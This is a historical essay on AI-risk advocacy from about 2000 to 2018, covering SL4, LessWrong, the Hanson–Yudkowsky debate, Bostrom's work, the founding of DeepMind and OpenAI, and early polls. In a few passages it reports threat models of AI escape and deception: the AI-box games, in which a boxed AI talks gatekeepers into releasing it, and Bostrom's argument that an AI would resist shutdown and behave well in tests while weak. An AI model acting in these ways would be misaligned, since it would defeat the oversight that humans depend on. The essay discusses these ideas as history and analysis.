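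Yudkowsky offered to play the AI in a private text chat. The other player, the gatekeeper, had to keep talking for at least two hours but could refuse any request for any reason. Yudkowsky would pay if he failed, and he was not allowed to offer real money or favors in return for his release. Nathan Russell was the first gatekeeper, in March 2002, with $10 at stake, and David McFadzean was the second, that July, with $20 at stake. Both had said beforehand that no argument could persuade them to let the AI out, but both did, and they confirmed it by email to the list.

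As agreed, neither side ever published the conversations. Yudkowsky reported in 2008 that he had since played three more games for much larger stakes, winning one and losing two. His three wins in five games show that some people who are sure they cannot be persuaded are wrong. The games are weak evidence of how well a box would contain a real AI, because the gatekeepers were few and had volunteered. Without transcripts, outsiders cannot tell whether Yudkowsky won with arguments a real AI might use or by appealing to something specific to the game, such as a gatekeeper's wish for others to take the danger seriously.

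### Bill Joy's warning to a mass readership

Few people outside these circles had heard of SL4, but Bill Joy's essay "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us" reached hundreds of thousands when Wired published it in April 2000. Joy was a co-founder and the chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, so readers could hardly dismiss him as an enemy of technology. He wrote that he began to worry after a 1998 conversation with the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who expected humans to merge with machines.

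Joy feared genetic engineering, nanotechnology and robotics. He thought small groups or even individuals would be able to misuse them with knowledge alone, whereas nuclear weapons require rare materials and large facilities. The products of these technologies might also copy themselves, so one mistake or attack could spread without limit. He expected computers by 2030 to be a million times as powerful as the personal computers of 2000, which he thought would be enough for robots as intelligent as people. Such robots might then outcompete humans for resources.

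He proposed "relinquishment", by which he meant that people should give up the most dangerous lines of research and even the pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge. He pointed out that the United States had given up biological weapons without waiting for other countries. He also wanted international verification and a code of conduct under which scientists would refuse dangerous work.

Newspapers in many countries covered the essay. That April, the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter put Joy on a panel at Stanford with Kurzweil and Moravec. Later that year, Scientific American's *Artificial Intelligentsia* reports, Joy was still asking, "Do we want to make a robotic intelligence that exceeds us?" John Seely Brown, the chief scientist of Xerox, and his co-author Paul Duguid replied that Joy had projected changes in technology but not in society. They pointed to genetically modified food,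 where public resistance had already changed what companies could sell. This example counts against Joy's picture of technologies that advance unchecked, although public resistance was also what he was trying to provoke.

Yudkowsky attacked the word "we". If humanity were united enough to give up AI, he wrote, it could end world hunger more easily. A ban would at best cover most countries, while cheaper computers brought AI within reach of the countries that had not signed, then of small factions, and eventually of "a lone hacker in a basement". He also thought that frightened people choose badly between risks. Someone might prefer a plan with a 5% chance of avoiding all danger and a 95% chance of facing a 90% risk of extinction to a plan with a certain 20% risk. The first plan's chance of extinction is

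0.95 × 0.90 = 85.5%

which is more than four times as high. The arithmetic is right, but he chose the numbers, and people who thought a ban more feasible than he did would have chosen others.

This was also why he opposed alarming the public. If people knew about AI and liked it, he expected more donations to nonprofit projects such as his own. If they feared it, he expected computers to keep improving anyway, while researchers lost the freedom to discuss safety openly and politicians demanded Asimov's laws. He thought it "spectacularly unlikely" that a group opposed to AI would ever describe the danger accurately.

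Joy's essay led to no lasting campaign, probably for several reasons. He founded no organization, and he gave ordinary readers nothing in particular to do because he was mainly asking scientists and companies for restraint. He also divided his warning among three technologies, and the machines he feared most were thirty years away. After September 2001, people who worried about mass destruction focused on terrorism. The people who had thought most about superintelligence were trying to build it, though they might otherwise have kept the subject in public view.

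### Hibbard's case for a public movement

Bill Hibbard, a scientist at the University of Wisconsin who had written a book on superintelligent machines, objected to the institute's attitude in *Critique of the SIAI Guidelines on Friendly AI* (Hibbard, 2003), which he posted to SL4 that May. Yudkowsky had trusted that the most advanced projects would attract the brightest researchers, who would be most likely to get safety right. Hibbard replied that the most powerful AIs would run on "$5,000,000,000 computers" rather than on anyone's desktop, and that the companies and governments that owned them, not the researchers, would give the AIs their own aims of profit and power.

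Hibbard concluded that only "a strong public movement driving government regulation" could force these owners to protect everyone else, and he wanted an agency to monitor AI development. He compared this regulation to the rules that stop companies from selling dangerous cars or polluting rivers. He accused the institute of contempt for the public and said the debate reminded him of arguing with Marxists in the 1960s and 1970s.

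Hibbard showed more foresight than Yudkowsky about who would own the machines. But he had less of an answer to the practical objection in *Creating Friendly AI* that an inspector can check whether a program has a required feature but not whether its makers have truly made it friendly. The institute asked him to draft a regulation that a government could enforce, and he wrote one. Although he did not start the movement, his argument for it is close to the one campaigners make today.

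### Bostrom takes the subject to academic readers

Bostrom gave the danger its current name in "Existential Risks", published in the *Journal of Evolution and Technology* in 2002. He sorted risks by how many people they affect and whether the victims can recover, and reserved the term "existential risk" for the worst kind. He called sudden extinctions "bangs" and listed eleven of them in rough order of probability. Yudkowsky noted that badly programmed superintelligence came fourth. The published list ranks it below the misuse of nanotechnology, nuclear war and the shutdown of a simulation in which we might be living.

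In Bostrom's example, someone asks an AI to solve a mathematical problem, and it turns the solar system into a giant calculator, killing the person who asked. Like MIRI today, he argued that people cannot learn to avoid such disasters by trial and error. He thought it would be a mistake to put the total chance of an existential disaster below 25%, though he offered this as a subjective judgment.

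Bostrom's short paper "Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence" appeared in a conference volume in 2003. In 1998 he had found it hard to see why anyone would build a superintelligence devoted to park benches. Now he described one whose top goal was making paperclips, which led it to turn the Earth and then parts of space into factories. He warned that its makers might give it such a goal by mistake, and that it need not have any human motives. But he did not ask anyone to stop building superintelligence. If it came first and was friendly, it could help with the dangers of nanotechnology, whereas if nanotechnology came first, people would have to survive the dangers of both. Bostrom therefore saw a case for speeding up superintelligence, as Yudkowsky had.

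These papers let other scholars cite the argument without linking to a mailing list, although transhumanists had founded the online journal that published them. In the 2002 paper, Bostrom complained that academics had written more about the dung fly than about existential risks. He also recommended raising public awareness so that politicians could have a constructive debate about what to do.

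## Blogs, LessWrong and the attempt to find a wider readership, 2006 to 2013

On 4 June 2006 Yudkowsky emailed drafts of two book chapters to SL4, the Extropians' chat list and several other lists. The first was about the danger from AI, and the second described the mistakes people make when they judge such dangers. Both were for *Global Catastrophic Risks*, a collection Bostrom was co-editing. In *Two draft papers*, Yudkowsky (2006) asked subscribers to report any gross mistakes. That August, Loosemore (2006), in *Loosemore's Collected Writings on SL4*, replied on the list to a section of the second chapter. For a decade, most of the argument about AI had taken place among subscribers to such lists.

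Overcoming Bias, a group blog about errors of judgment, opened that November, with Hanson and Yudkowsky as its main writers. Each post had its own address, so other writers could link to it and search engines could find it. Newcomers could comment without joining a mailing list or catching up on its past arguments. Yudkowsky posted almost daily into 2009, on probability, language, quantum mechanics and ethics as well as AI. Readers call these essays the Sequences.

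In 2009 Eliezer Yudkowsky used his blog posts on reasoning to start LessWrong, where any registered user could publish and readers voted on one another's posts. For the first few months he asked contributors not to write about the Singularity or human-level AI, to keep a new site about reasoning from becoming one about AI. He later put the same lessons into *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, which the Singularity Institute's director called the most popular Harry Potter fan fiction in the world.

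The institute sought out influential people as well as readers. From 2006 it held the Singularity Summit, a yearly conference for technologists, futurists and entrepreneurs. The conference gave the institute much of its access to academics and business leaders. Peter Thiel, a co-founder of PayPal, gave the institute $100,000 in February 2006.

### Reasoning first, the danger second

Yudkowsky wrote about reasoning for so long because he thought people judged rare disasters badly even when they had the facts. In *Cognitive biases potentially affecting judgment of global risks* (2006), he supported this with decades of psychology experiments. People on flood plains tend to treat the worst flood they remember as the worst that can happen. When a dam stops the small floods, they take fewer precautions, and the average yearly damage goes up. Nobody remembers an extinction, so Yudkowsky expected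 people to underestimate that risk too.

People also respond little to the size of a disaster. Researchers asked three groups what tax increase they would accept to save birds from drowning in oil ponds. The average was $80 for 2,000 birds, $78 for 20,000 and $88 for 200,000. By this reasoning, a campaigner gains little by citing a much larger number of victims.

Detail misleads people as well. In one experiment, forecasters gave a higher probability to a Russian invasion of Poland followed by a break in relations between the United States and the Soviet Union than other forecasters gave to the break alone. That can't be right, since every added condition can only make a story less likely. People also overestimate the chance that a series of likely things will all happen, and underestimate the chance that at least one of several unlikely things will. For seven independent events, the chances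 are:

all seven happen, at 90% each: 0.9^7 ≈ 48%

at least one happens, at 10% each: 1 − 0.9^7 ≈ 52%

Yudkowsky put extinction in the second group because it could happen in many ways, and he noted that "this or that or something else" makes a dull prophecy. He thought films did further harm by supplying the detail. Reporters brought up the *Terminator* films as if they were historical cases, which he called "generalization from fictional evidence".

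Yudkowsky's last example was an experiment in which smoke came under the door of a room. Of the people sitting alone, 75% left to report it, but only 10% did so when they sat with two actors who ignored it. Each person looks to the others to judge whether there is an emergency, and sees them looking calm. He suggested that people who ask why nobody is acting on an existential risk may be doing the same thing. The hundred privately worried legislators are in a similar position.

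The chapter therefore predicts that the public will neglect extinction even after hearing about it, and that people who have learned about these errors will judge it better. Only the second prediction justified years of essays on reasoning, and the chapter's own evidence for it is mixed. Training helped in one experiment, where people gave ranges they were 98% sure contained the right answer. The answer fell outside the range 34% of the time before training and 19% afterward, when it should have done so about 2% of the time. In another experiment, mock jurors judged whether a city should have foreseen a flood. Warning them about hindsight bias made no difference, with 56% of the warned jurors and 57% of the others finding the city negligent. Politically knowledgeable people were more prone to some biases, because they knew more that they could use against arguments they disliked. Yudkowsky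 warned that his own chapter could harm readers in this way if they looked for biases only in their opponents.

Yudkowsky wrote the chapter for people who study existential risks, but it soon reached others. In *Heuristics and Biases* (2007), the entrepreneur Ben Casnocha, who knew him, called it the best discussion of its subject he had read. *On Cognitive Biases and Markets* (2007) recommended it to readers of the finance blog Naked Capitalism, on the grounds that many people would regard an economic collapse as the end of life as they knew it. A third blog post, *Existential Risks* (2007), passed on the chapter's message about extinction. Three blogs are limited evidence, but they suggest that readers could accept the chapter's lessons about reasoning while ignoring the danger it described.

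Not all LessWrong users reached Yudkowsky's conclusion. Scott Alexander, one of the site's best-known writers, surveyed them in 2011 and received 1,090 responses. Asked which disaster was most likely to kill over 90% of humanity before 2100, 17.8% chose an engineered pandemic, the most common answer, and 16.5% chose unfriendly AI. The share choosing AI was high by the standards of the general public, though many users may have come to the site already interested in AI.

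### The Hanson–Yudkowsky debate

Between June and December 2008, Hanson and Yudkowsky argued on Overcoming Bias about how an intelligence explosion would go. Alexander, who had found the blog a few months earlier, recalls in *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* that thousands of readers followed the debate. He compares its standing among transhumanists to that of the Lincoln–Douglas debates.

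Both men expected machine intelligence to transform the world. In a later summary, quoted in the critique *Contra Hanson on AI Risk*, Hanson said that some time in the next few centuries the world economy would probably go through a transition lasting about a decade, after which it might double every few months instead of every fifteen years. He expected the whole economy to speed up together, while Yudkowsky expected one AI to pull away from everyone else fast, which they called "foom". By fast he meant "weeks or hours rather than years or decades", in a passage quoted in *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, a 2023 review of their predictions.

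The posts collected in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) begin that November, with Hanson asking readers to imagine they were investors considering a company called UberTool. The company plans to build tools that improve its other tools, keep the improvements secret, and emerge only when it can dominate most industries. Hanson asked what would convince an investor that this plan had even a tiny chance of working.

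The nearest real case Hanson knew of was Douglas Engelbart, who proposed in 1962 to use computers to make his team better at improving computers. By 1968 the team could demonstrate the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing, but it lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and never came close to taking over anything. Hanson thought this was because useful tools need thousands of small insights, which usually come from a large community of builders and users. He also listed conditions that let one competitor leave the rest behind, including a few crucial design choices and early wins that make later wins easier. He said leaked information and shared standards help the others keep up, and he thought farming and industry had spread widely because their methods leaked.

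Yudkowsky answered that Engelbart's tools had not changed Engelbart's brain. He saw history as the work of two processes that find good designs, natural selection and human thought. Each had produced better and better designs while barely changing itself. Genes seldom alter how natural selection works, and scientists have not redesigned the brain. He thought an AI that understood its own code could improve its own ability to make improvements, so past growth rates were a poor guide to what it would do.

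Hanson had objected in 1996 that each step might be much harder than the last. Yudkowsky replied that evolution had applied roughly constant pressure on the line that led to humans, and had not needed exponentially more time for each gain. Hanson did not think this was enough. He said he was relying on what economists had learned from many past innovations, while Yudkowsky was relying on his own untested theory.

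Neither man persuaded the other, and by December they were writing about why they disagreed. They debated again in June 2011 before an audience at the trading firm Jane Street Capital. Hanson (2011) reports in *Hanson Debating Yudkowsky, Jun 2011* that Yudkowsky's side fell from 45 votes to 32, and Hanson's from 40 to 33. Hanson gave this win little weight because he thought contrarians usually win such debates. In 2013 the institute, by then called MIRI, published the collected posts as a book of more than 700 pages. Yudkowsky's technical follow-up, announced that year in *New report*, still listed as a question to study whether to expect a takeoff by one project or by the whole economy. In *Foom Debate, Again*, Hanson still held that research on economic growth was the right place to look for the answer.

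### How the predictions turned out

*Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* finds Hanson's predictions slightly better than Yudkowsky's. Yudkowsky was right that Cyc, a project to type human knowledge into a database by hand, was a dead end, whereas Hanson had thought it promising. AI also advanced well ahead of brain emulation, which Hanson had thought marginally more likely to come first. But Yudkowsky had expected AI projects to differ so much that an advance in one would rarely help the others. Most of the field now uses similar neural networks, and developers copy one another's improvements. He had also thought better algorithms would matter far more than computing power, and guessed that a desktop computer from 2008 could run a mind about as smart as a human's. Progress has depended on vast amounts of computing power.

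Yudkowsky draws a different conclusion, arguing that systems such as GPT-3 became general with a simpler design than even he had argued for, and that Hanson would not have expected them to exist. The review's author searched the debate for a clear statement of that prediction and found none. Yudkowsky has acknowledged that AI gained a great deal of ability through scale, without the self-improvement he had thought necessary. Some readers dispute the points given to Hanson. One commenter on *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* notes that merging what two networks have learned can require them to have the same starting point and early training, which most large language models do not share.

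All of this concerns progress towards human-level AI. It has much less bearing on what happens when AIs do most of the work of improving AI, which was the main question in 2008. Alexander thinks Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, has taken over from Hanson in arguing that this change will be gradual. Christiano expects world output to double over four years before it first doubles in one. He answers Yudkowsky's argument from evolution by pointing out that evolution was not selecting apes for science or technology, so a small change could suddenly make them much better at both. Companies, he argues, are already trying to make AI useful, so they would have found such easy gains along the way. He still gives a fast takeoff about a one in three chance.

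The speed of takeoff matters to anyone who wants to warn the public. Alexander points out that a slow takeoff would make the danger obvious while governments still had time to act, so building the capacity to steer governments would be worthwhile. A sudden takeoff might give no warning, so the technical work would have to be ready beforehand. Hanson, who expects a slow takeoff, told AI Impacts that if many people worry in public before AI is an acute problem, others will learn to treat such worries as false alarms and take them less seriously when it is.

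### The stocktaking of 2012

In March 2012 Luke Muehlhauser, who had become the Singularity Institute's executive director the year before, asked what two decades of discussion had produced. His first answer was "lots of talking", which he estimated at hundreds of thousands of hours on the Extropians list, SL4, the blogs and in person. He defended this talking as the usual first step toward doing anything else.

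Bostrom had directed the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford since 2005, and Muehlhauser counted it as the only other major research institute largely focused on existential risk. Some wealthy donors and thousands of other people had decided that AI mattered more than anything else. Muehlhauser mentioned press coverage and talks, but the audiences he singled out were AI researchers, influential people and a growing community of donors who wanted to do the most good, and did not include voters.

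Research had produced the least. Most of it had gone into becoming "less confused" about the problem, and most of the known problems did not yet have exact definitions. The institute had more peer-reviewed publications forthcoming in 2012 than it had published from 2001 to 2011. It had kept nearly all its technical work from 2005 to 2007 private, partly to avoid helping others build AI before anyone knew how to make it safe. This may have been prudent, but it left outsiders with little except the institute's essays to judge it by.

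### The critics

Dale Carrico, who taught rhetoric, had been attacking transhumanists on his blog for years. In 2007 he argued that their talk of superintelligence, immortality and limitless wealth drew attention away from the real problems technology was already causing, and from the politics needed to solve them. He also thought their hopes resembled religious ones. A commenter who signed as Utilitarian answered ten of Carrico's points one at a time. He agreed that many transhumanists were too confident about dates and ignored politics. But he thought a resemblance to religion proved nothing, since critics could say the same of environmentalism or socialism. He also gave more weight than Carrico did to people who would live in the far future.

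Another commenter brought up the would-be AI builder who thought he had almost destroyed the world, and put the chance that an amateur could have done so over a Christmas vacation at "a fat zero". Utilitarian agreed about the amateur but defended a more modest claim, that published research could make later corporate or military projects more careful. Carrico's charge of distraction was hard to support in 2007, when the audience was too small to draw much attention from other problems. Critics made the charge again in 2023, when the audience was far larger.

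There was better evidence for the complaint that the community was narrow and talked mostly to itself, and much of it came from insiders. Muehlhauser wrote that Yudkowsky's *Creating Friendly AI* invented its own terms and cited hardly any of the relevant research, and that these habits persisted. As late as 2006 Yudkowsky said there were no major works to cite. LessWrong also reran old posts for discussion, including Hanson's summary of Yudkowsky's position in *Seq Rerun AI Go Foom*. When Muehlhauser's stocktaking gave Yudkowsky the longest section, one reader objected that outsiders already accused the community of worshipping him. A programmer added that Yudkowsky had never built practical AI, and that people who had would not trust his intuitions about it. Utilitarian had answered this kind of criticism in 2007 by saying that the movement had no single guru and that its leading figures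 criticized one another. Yudkowsky's debate with Hanson is a good example, though both men came from the Extropians list.

The science writer Adam Becker extended the criticism to Silicon Valley in *More Everything Forever* (2025). He argues that its billionaires took their dream of superintelligence and space settlement from these circles, and that the dream rests on poor science and excuses them from dealing with problems on Earth. Others charge that the same circles helped to start the AI companies. Yudkowsky's 2006 chapter contains a reply to part of this criticism: "If there are no factual errors, then what matters the psychology?" A billionaire's reasons for liking an idea do not make it false, but Becker also disputes the facts. For example, he doubts that intelligence is a single quantity that a machine could keep increasing, an objection that needs a technical answer.

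### What later arguments took from the forums

The blogs were easier to cite than the mailing lists, and some later arguments can be traced directly to them. Christiano's 2018 essay on takeoff speeds revisits Hanson's reasons for expecting gradual change. Yudkowsky opened a widely read 2017 essay with the smoke-filled room experiment. Muehlhauser reported in 2012 that Bostrom was writing a book to organize a decade of published and unpublished work by the two institutes, and *Superintelligence* came out in 2014. Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI risk research, kept a copy of Muehlhauser's timeline as it appeared on LessWrong, though he was working at Open Philanthropy by then.

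Other ideas, such as Good's self-improving machine, are older than the forums. A politician who warns today that AI could escape control may have got the idea from LessWrong, from Good by way of a textbook, or from *The Terminator*. Unless the politician names a source, we can't tell which.

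## AI risk reaches the press while its advocates address experts, 2014 to 2022

In spring 2014, Stephen Hawking, then the most famous living physicist, brought an argument from the old mailing lists to the British newspaper The Independent. He wrote *Transcendence looks at the implications of artificial intelligence* with the computer scientist Stuart Russell and the physicists Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek. They opened with a new film starring Johnny Depp and warned that dismissing highly intelligent machines as science fiction could be "potentially our worst mistake in history". They took the idea of an intelligence explosion from Good and the word "singularity" from Vinge. They wrote that AI's short-term impact depends on who controls it, and its long-term impact on "whether it can be controlled at all". They compared humanity's response to AI to hearing that aliens would arrive in a few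 decades and replying only that we would leave the lights on.

The article said that hardly anyone outside four nonprofit institutes was doing serious research on the problem. One was MIRI, and another was the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge, which Hawking, Russell and Tegmark advised. On a Cambridge website, Moss (2014) described the article as a call for more research. Its last line told "all of us" to ask what we could do, but the article suggested nothing for readers who could neither do research nor fund it.

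Other writers treated the warning more playfully. TechRadar's *Stephen Hawking warns of a future where Siri is in control* assured fans of the video game Halo that Cortana, the character Microsoft's digital assistant was named after, "would never harm humanity". Wei's *We should take Skynet seriously* relayed the warning to blog readers, using the name of the murderous computer network in the *Terminator* films. The scientists had partly invited such references by starting with a film themselves.

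### From a scholarly book to an open letter

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* came out that summer and sold well for a dense book from a university press. He developed two arguments familiar from the mailing lists, that a superintelligence need not be kind and that almost any goal would give it a reason to resist shutdown. An AI with a bad goal would also have reason to behave well while it was weak, so good behavior in tests would not prove it safe. Even simple instructions could fail, as when an AI told to make people smile might paralyze their faces into permanent grins. Bostrom warned in the preface that many of his points were probably wrong.

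Elon Musk, who ran the carmaker Tesla and the rocket company SpaceX, recommended the book on Twitter in August 2014 and called AI "potentially more dangerous than nukes". In October he told an audience at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that developing AI was like "summoning the demon". He also suggested national or international regulation, but the headlines focused on the demon remark. In December Hawking told the BBC that full AI "could spell the end of the human race".

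In January 2015, Tim Urban published two long essays, illustrated with stick figures, on his blog Wait But Why. He wrote for people unlikely to read Bostrom's book, and argued that superintelligence would probably arrive within many of his readers' lifetimes and would lead to either extinction or immortality. His main example was Turry, an AI that a small company builds to write friendly notes in convincing handwriting. Turry becomes superintelligent, kills everyone and keeps producing notes. Musk recommended these essays too.

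That same month, the Future of Life Institute, which Tegmark had co-founded the year before, published an open letter on AI. It called for research to make AI systems "robust and beneficial" and did not mention extinction. Thousands of people signed, including Hawking, Musk and leading researchers at AI companies, and Musk gave the institute $10 million for such research. The letter's mild wording had helped to attract researchers who would not have signed a warning about doom. But the news site CNET reported that experts had signed a letter to protect mankind from machines, so readers who saw only the headline still got a message of doom.

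AI drew its biggest audience of these years in March 2016, when a program from the London company DeepMind beat one of the world's best players at Go. *Ego, fear and money*, a New York Times history of the AI companies by Metz, Weise and colleagues (2023), reports that 200 million people watched. Most researchers had thought such a win was ten years away.

### Why advocates kept talking to experts

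Most advocates used the publicity to reach researchers, donors and officials rather than to start a public campaign. The Future of Life Institute drafted its letter around a conference in Puerto Rico that was closed to journalists so that researchers could speak candidly. In 2017 the Centre for Effective Altruism, which promotes the use of evidence to do the most good, advised its supporters to spread complicated ideas through books, events and long conversations, because the mass media strips them of nuance. MIRI did not make the public a main audience until after 2022.

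Advocates addressed experts partly because only specialists could do the missing research, and many specialists disliked the alarm about AI. In 2015 Andrew Ng, then chief scientist of the Chinese internet company Baidu, compared worrying about killer robots to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. Researchers also complained that newspapers illustrated sober articles on the subject with pictures of the Terminator. Advocates who attracted more such coverage risked losing the specialists' support.

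Bostrom (2011), in *Information Hazards*, had explained how ridicule could do lasting damage. Some subjects attract crackpots, so serious academics avoid them for fear of looking like crackpots themselves. Good researchers who take up such a subject may unfairly lose their reputations, and society may lose the research because the ablest people and their sponsors stay away. Those who do work on the subject may use mathematics and expensive equipment that crackpots find hard to imitate, even when simpler methods would work better.

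Advocates also feared that AI would become a partisan issue. American voters had divided by party over climate change, which made it harder for politicians on one side to act on what scientists told them. Yudkowsky had argued in "Politics is the Mind-Killer", a 2007 essay well known on LessWrong, that people in a political fight treat arguments as soldiers and think that criticizing their own side's arguments helps the enemy. By this reasoning, if one party took up AI risk, the other would have a motive to deny it whatever the evidence.

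A 2018 survey of Americans by Oxford's Center for the Governance of AI (GovAI) found little sign of a partisan split. *General attitudes toward AI* reports that Democrats were somewhat more supportive of developing AI than Republicans. But *High-level machine intelligence* found no statistically significant difference between the parties on machines that could do almost all economically relevant tasks better than a typical person. These findings fit the advocates' hope that a subject the parties had not fought over would stay nonpartisan, but they can't show that a public campaign would have divided people, since nobody had run one.

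### Information hazards

Bostrom's 2011 paper also contained a more general reason for caution. He defined an information hazard as a risk that spreading true information will cause harm or help someone cause it. The information can be data, such as the genetic sequence of a deadly virus, or just an idea. The thought of using nuclear fission to make a bomb may be all the guidance a capable physicist needs, and showing that a bomb is possible encourages others to build one.

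Drawing attention to an idea can be dangerous even when the idea is already public, a risk Bostrom called an attention hazard. There are countless ways to do harm, so an enemy must search for the effective ones, and defenders who talk constantly about viruses show the enemy where to look. Bostrom noted that the better people are at identifying their own worst vulnerabilities, the more useful their conclusions are to an attacker. He also thought vivid descriptions could set off reactions that the same facts in dry prose would not.

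Applied to AI, this suggests that someone who hears that superintelligence could end the world may remember mainly that it would be the most powerful technology ever built. Bostrom did not apply the idea to AI in this way, and his examples came mostly from weapons. But he granted that studying existential risk might do more harm than good, because a person with a good idea is tempted to share it. The LessWrong community quickly took up the term "information hazard". The earliest version of *Information Hazards*, an entry in the community's reference wiki on the Alignment Forum, dates from June 2012.

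The paper gives less support to secrecy than its title suggests. Bostrom aimed to catalogue harms and did not weigh them against the benefits of openness. He thought the best response was often to do nothing, and that when partial information causes harm, releasing more may solve the problem. Clumsy attempts to suppress information tend to draw attention to it. *Spycatcher*, a rather dull memoir by a British intelligence officer, became a bestseller after Margaret Thatcher's government tried to ban it. Bostrom also warned that secrecy has often served insiders, who gain status from knowing what others do not.

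### The charge that warnings sped AI up

The accusation that people who warned about AI helped to create it starts with DeepMind. In 2010 the neuroscientist Demis Hassabis and two colleagues wanted money to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine that could do anything the brain can do. All three had connections to Yudkowsky, who introduced Hassabis to Peter Thiel, according to Metz and colleagues. Thiel was already funding the Singularity Institute's work and, according to LittleSis, a database of links between powerful people, he also funded the institute's conference.

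Hassabis had prepared for a year. He knew that Thiel loved chess, so he talked to him about chess before mentioning his company. Sebastian Mallaby, Hassabis's biographer, said at the Council on Foreign Relations' *CFR Fellows’ Book Launch Series* that Hassabis met Thiel at the Singularity conference, remarked that chess is all about the balance between the bishop and the knight, and got an invitation to Thiel's house for the next day. Metz and colleagues mention a cocktail party at the house but not the conference. In both accounts, Thiel became the first major investor, and Metz and colleagues put his investment at £1.4 million, or about $2.25 million.

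Around 2012, Musk, DeepMind's next investor, told Hassabis that he planned to settle Mars so that humanity could survive a disaster on Earth. Hassabis replied that the plan would work unless superintelligent machines followed people there. Musk had not thought of that, and the warning soon led him to invest in DeepMind to stay close to the technology. He later tried to buy the company, according to Mallaby, but Google bought it in 2014 for about $650 million.

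Musk's fear also led to OpenAI. At his birthday party in July 2015, he argued with Google's chief executive, Larry Page, who expected people to merge with machines and wanted the best form of intelligence to win. Page called him a "specieist" for favoring humans. A few weeks later, Musk had dinner with several researchers and Sam Altman, who ran a start-up program. By the end of the year they founded OpenAI as a nonprofit rival to Google. Yudkowsky despaired at its founding, and according to *Open AI Dangerous Technology* (2023), he recalled crying alone at night and thinking, "so this is what humanity will elect to do".

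Some of OpenAI's money came from people who worried about AI, including a $30 million grant from Open Philanthropy in 2017. Dario Amodei, a researcher with ties to the effective altruists, later left OpenAI because he thought it had become too commercial, and in 2021 he was one of about 15 people who founded Anthropic. Metz and colleagues call it a paradox that those who say they worry most about AI are among the most determined to build it.

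In a 2023 tweet quoted in *Open AI Dangerous Technology*, Altman credited Yudkowsky with having "done more to accelerate AGI" than any other person, and suggested that this might one day earn him the Nobel Peace Prize. The Spectator's *The end is nigh* adds that Altman called him "critical in the decision" to start OpenAI. Altman knew how OpenAI began, so his account is some evidence of Yudkowsky's influence, but he was also teasing a critic who wanted his company to stop.

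### Whether the companies would have existed anyway

Hassabis had wanted to build AI since his teens, according to Mallaby, so he did not get the idea from Yudkowsky. Mallaby also says that Hassabis's first company, which made computer games, failed because he demanded too much of its engineers. In 2010 Hassabis lacked money. In *Why AGI is bigger than the industrial revolution*, an interview, he recalls that almost nobody was then working on AI and that everyone considered it a dead end. Mallaby says there was "no plan B" and nobody else crazy enough to invest. These accounts are the best evidence that the introduction mattered, but they come from a founder and his biographer, and founders tend to remember how few people believed in them.

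By 2012, money for AI research had become easier to find. That year Geoffrey Hinton, a professor at the University of Toronto, and two students trained a neural network that recognized everyday objects with surprising accuracy. Hinton had worked on neural networks for decades before anyone on LessWrong wrote about them. Baidu offered the three $12 million, but Hinton turned it down and organized an auction. DeepMind dropped out early. Microsoft left when the price passed $30 million, returned at $37 million, and left again. Hinton stopped the bidding at $44 million because he preferred to work for Google, although Baidu was willing to go higher. By the end of that year, Google and Facebook were also trying to buy DeepMind.

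Large companies would very probably have spent heavily on neural networks without Thiel, Yudkowsky or the Singularity Summit. But they would have had less reason to aim at AGI so early, and DeepMind might have started years later or not at all. OpenAI is harder to explain without the warnings, since Musk's fear of what Google would do with AI was a large part of why he funded it. OpenAI also changed what Google did. Google had its own language models but had been slow to offer them to the public when OpenAI released ChatGPT in 2022. Mallaby told the Council on Foreign Relations that Hassabis's reaction was "this is war". Google then hurried out a chatbot.

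On this evidence, the warnings probably made the race start sooner and run faster, though nobody can measure by how much, and the underlying technology would have come anyway. The founders reply that somebody was going to build AGI and it had better be people who understood the danger. Mustafa Suleyman, one of DeepMind's founders, saw no contradiction in building a technology while trying to reduce its harms. But the early safeguards did not hold up well. DeepMind's founders made Google agree to an independent ethics board and a ban on military use, but Musk had no say over the company after the sale, and OpenAI set up a for-profit company and took $1 billion from Microsoft in 2019.

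Thiel, Musk and Altman became interested in superintelligence through conferences, private introductions and a scholarly book rather than a mass campaign, which is how the expert strategy was supposed to work. This history is therefore weak evidence against telling the public, though critics often cite it that way. A billionaire who hears that AI could take over the world can, unlike a voter, found a laboratory, so Bostrom's attention hazard seems to apply most strongly to the audience that advocates thought was safest.

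### What the public thought, 2014 to 2018

Pollsters rarely asked about AI risk before 2023. Biały and colleagues reviewed 251 studies, more than half of them from 2023 or 2024, and were surprised to find almost nothing about AGI.

In December 2014, the polling company YouGov asked Americans whether Hawking was right that AI could end humanity. *Four out of ten under-30s think that artificial intelligence will probably lead* reports that 27% said it probably would and 50% said it probably would not. Among people under 30, 38% said it probably would, as did 17% of those over 65.

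Monmouth University conducted the first careful poll between 30 March and 2 April 2015, telephoning a random sample of 1,005 American adults. Interviewers asked how worried respondents were that artificially intelligent machines "could eventually pose a threat to the existence of the human race", and offered four answers from "very" to "not at all" worried.

Of the respondents, 16% were "very worried" and 28% "somewhat worried", or 44% in all. Several things may have raised this measure of concern. The question named the danger, and it followed others about armed drones and robots that run nuclear power plants. Almost a third of the respondents had said they had never heard the term "artificial intelligence". When Monmouth asked the question again in 2023, 55% were worried.

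These answers show little effect from the previous year's publicity. Among people who had heard a lot about recent developments in AI, 44% were worried, the same as everyone else, and among those who had heard nothing, 47% were. Only about 120 people were in the first group, so its margin of error is around nine points, and having heard about AI isn't the same as having heard Hawking's warning. Education made a much larger difference. 54% of people with a high school education or less were worried, compared with 28% of college graduates. The young were no more worried than the old, although YouGov had found them far more likely to expect AI to end humanity. This may be because people can believe in a danger without worrying about it, and the two polls also reached people in different ways.

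Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe ran the much broader GovAI survey of 2018. GovAI published the results in January 2019 and complained that public opinion had played little part in discussions of AI policy. According to GovAI's *Methodology*, YouGov interviewed 2,387 people online between 6 and 14 June 2018, then matched them to census data to get a sample of 2,000 that resembled American adults. Zhang and Dafoe registered their analysis in advance, so they could not choose their comparisons after seeing the results.

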